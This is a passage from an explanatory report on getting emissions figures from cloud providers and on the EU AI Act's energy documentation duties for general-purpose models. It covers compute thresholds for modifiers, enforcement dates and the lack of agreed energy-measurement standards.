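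Teams that train in the cloud can sometimes get an emissions figure from their provider. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) reports that Google Cloud breaks emissions down by project, region and service, and that AWS launched a console in April 2026 that breaks them down by service and region. Microsoft has a dashboard for its cloud customers but doesn't separate AI services from the rest. A team that runs each training effort in its own Google Cloud project could report that project's figure directly, after checking whether it is location-based or market-based.

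### The EU's energy documentation duty

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy use, but this won't give readers many figures to compare. Providers don't have to publish the documentation, which the European Commission says they must give to its AI Office on request. They must also give companies building on their models information such as intended tasks and training data, but the Commission doesn't list energy use as part of this. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both requirements unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations.

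The Commission's threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models applies to models that can generate language, images or video. Someone who modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate the original computation, they should use a third of 10^23 operations as the threshold instead, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields.

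The 8-billion-parameter example is far below the one-third limit. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is 500 times the 4.8 × 10^20 operations in the example. A team would have to continue pretraining on 5 trillion tokens to reach the limit.

A modifier who crosses the limit has to document only the modification, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

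These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Separate amendments delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

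Enforcement of the EU's AI Act has begun without an agreed method for measuring models' energy use. In October 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy by encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's objectives for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). According to Bundesnetzagentur, the code of practice for these models includes a form for recording energy use, but the technical standards are still missing. Providers may meanwhile estimate energy from computation, but for 337 H100-hours the methods compared earlier give estimates from 118 to 352 kWh, excluding cooling.
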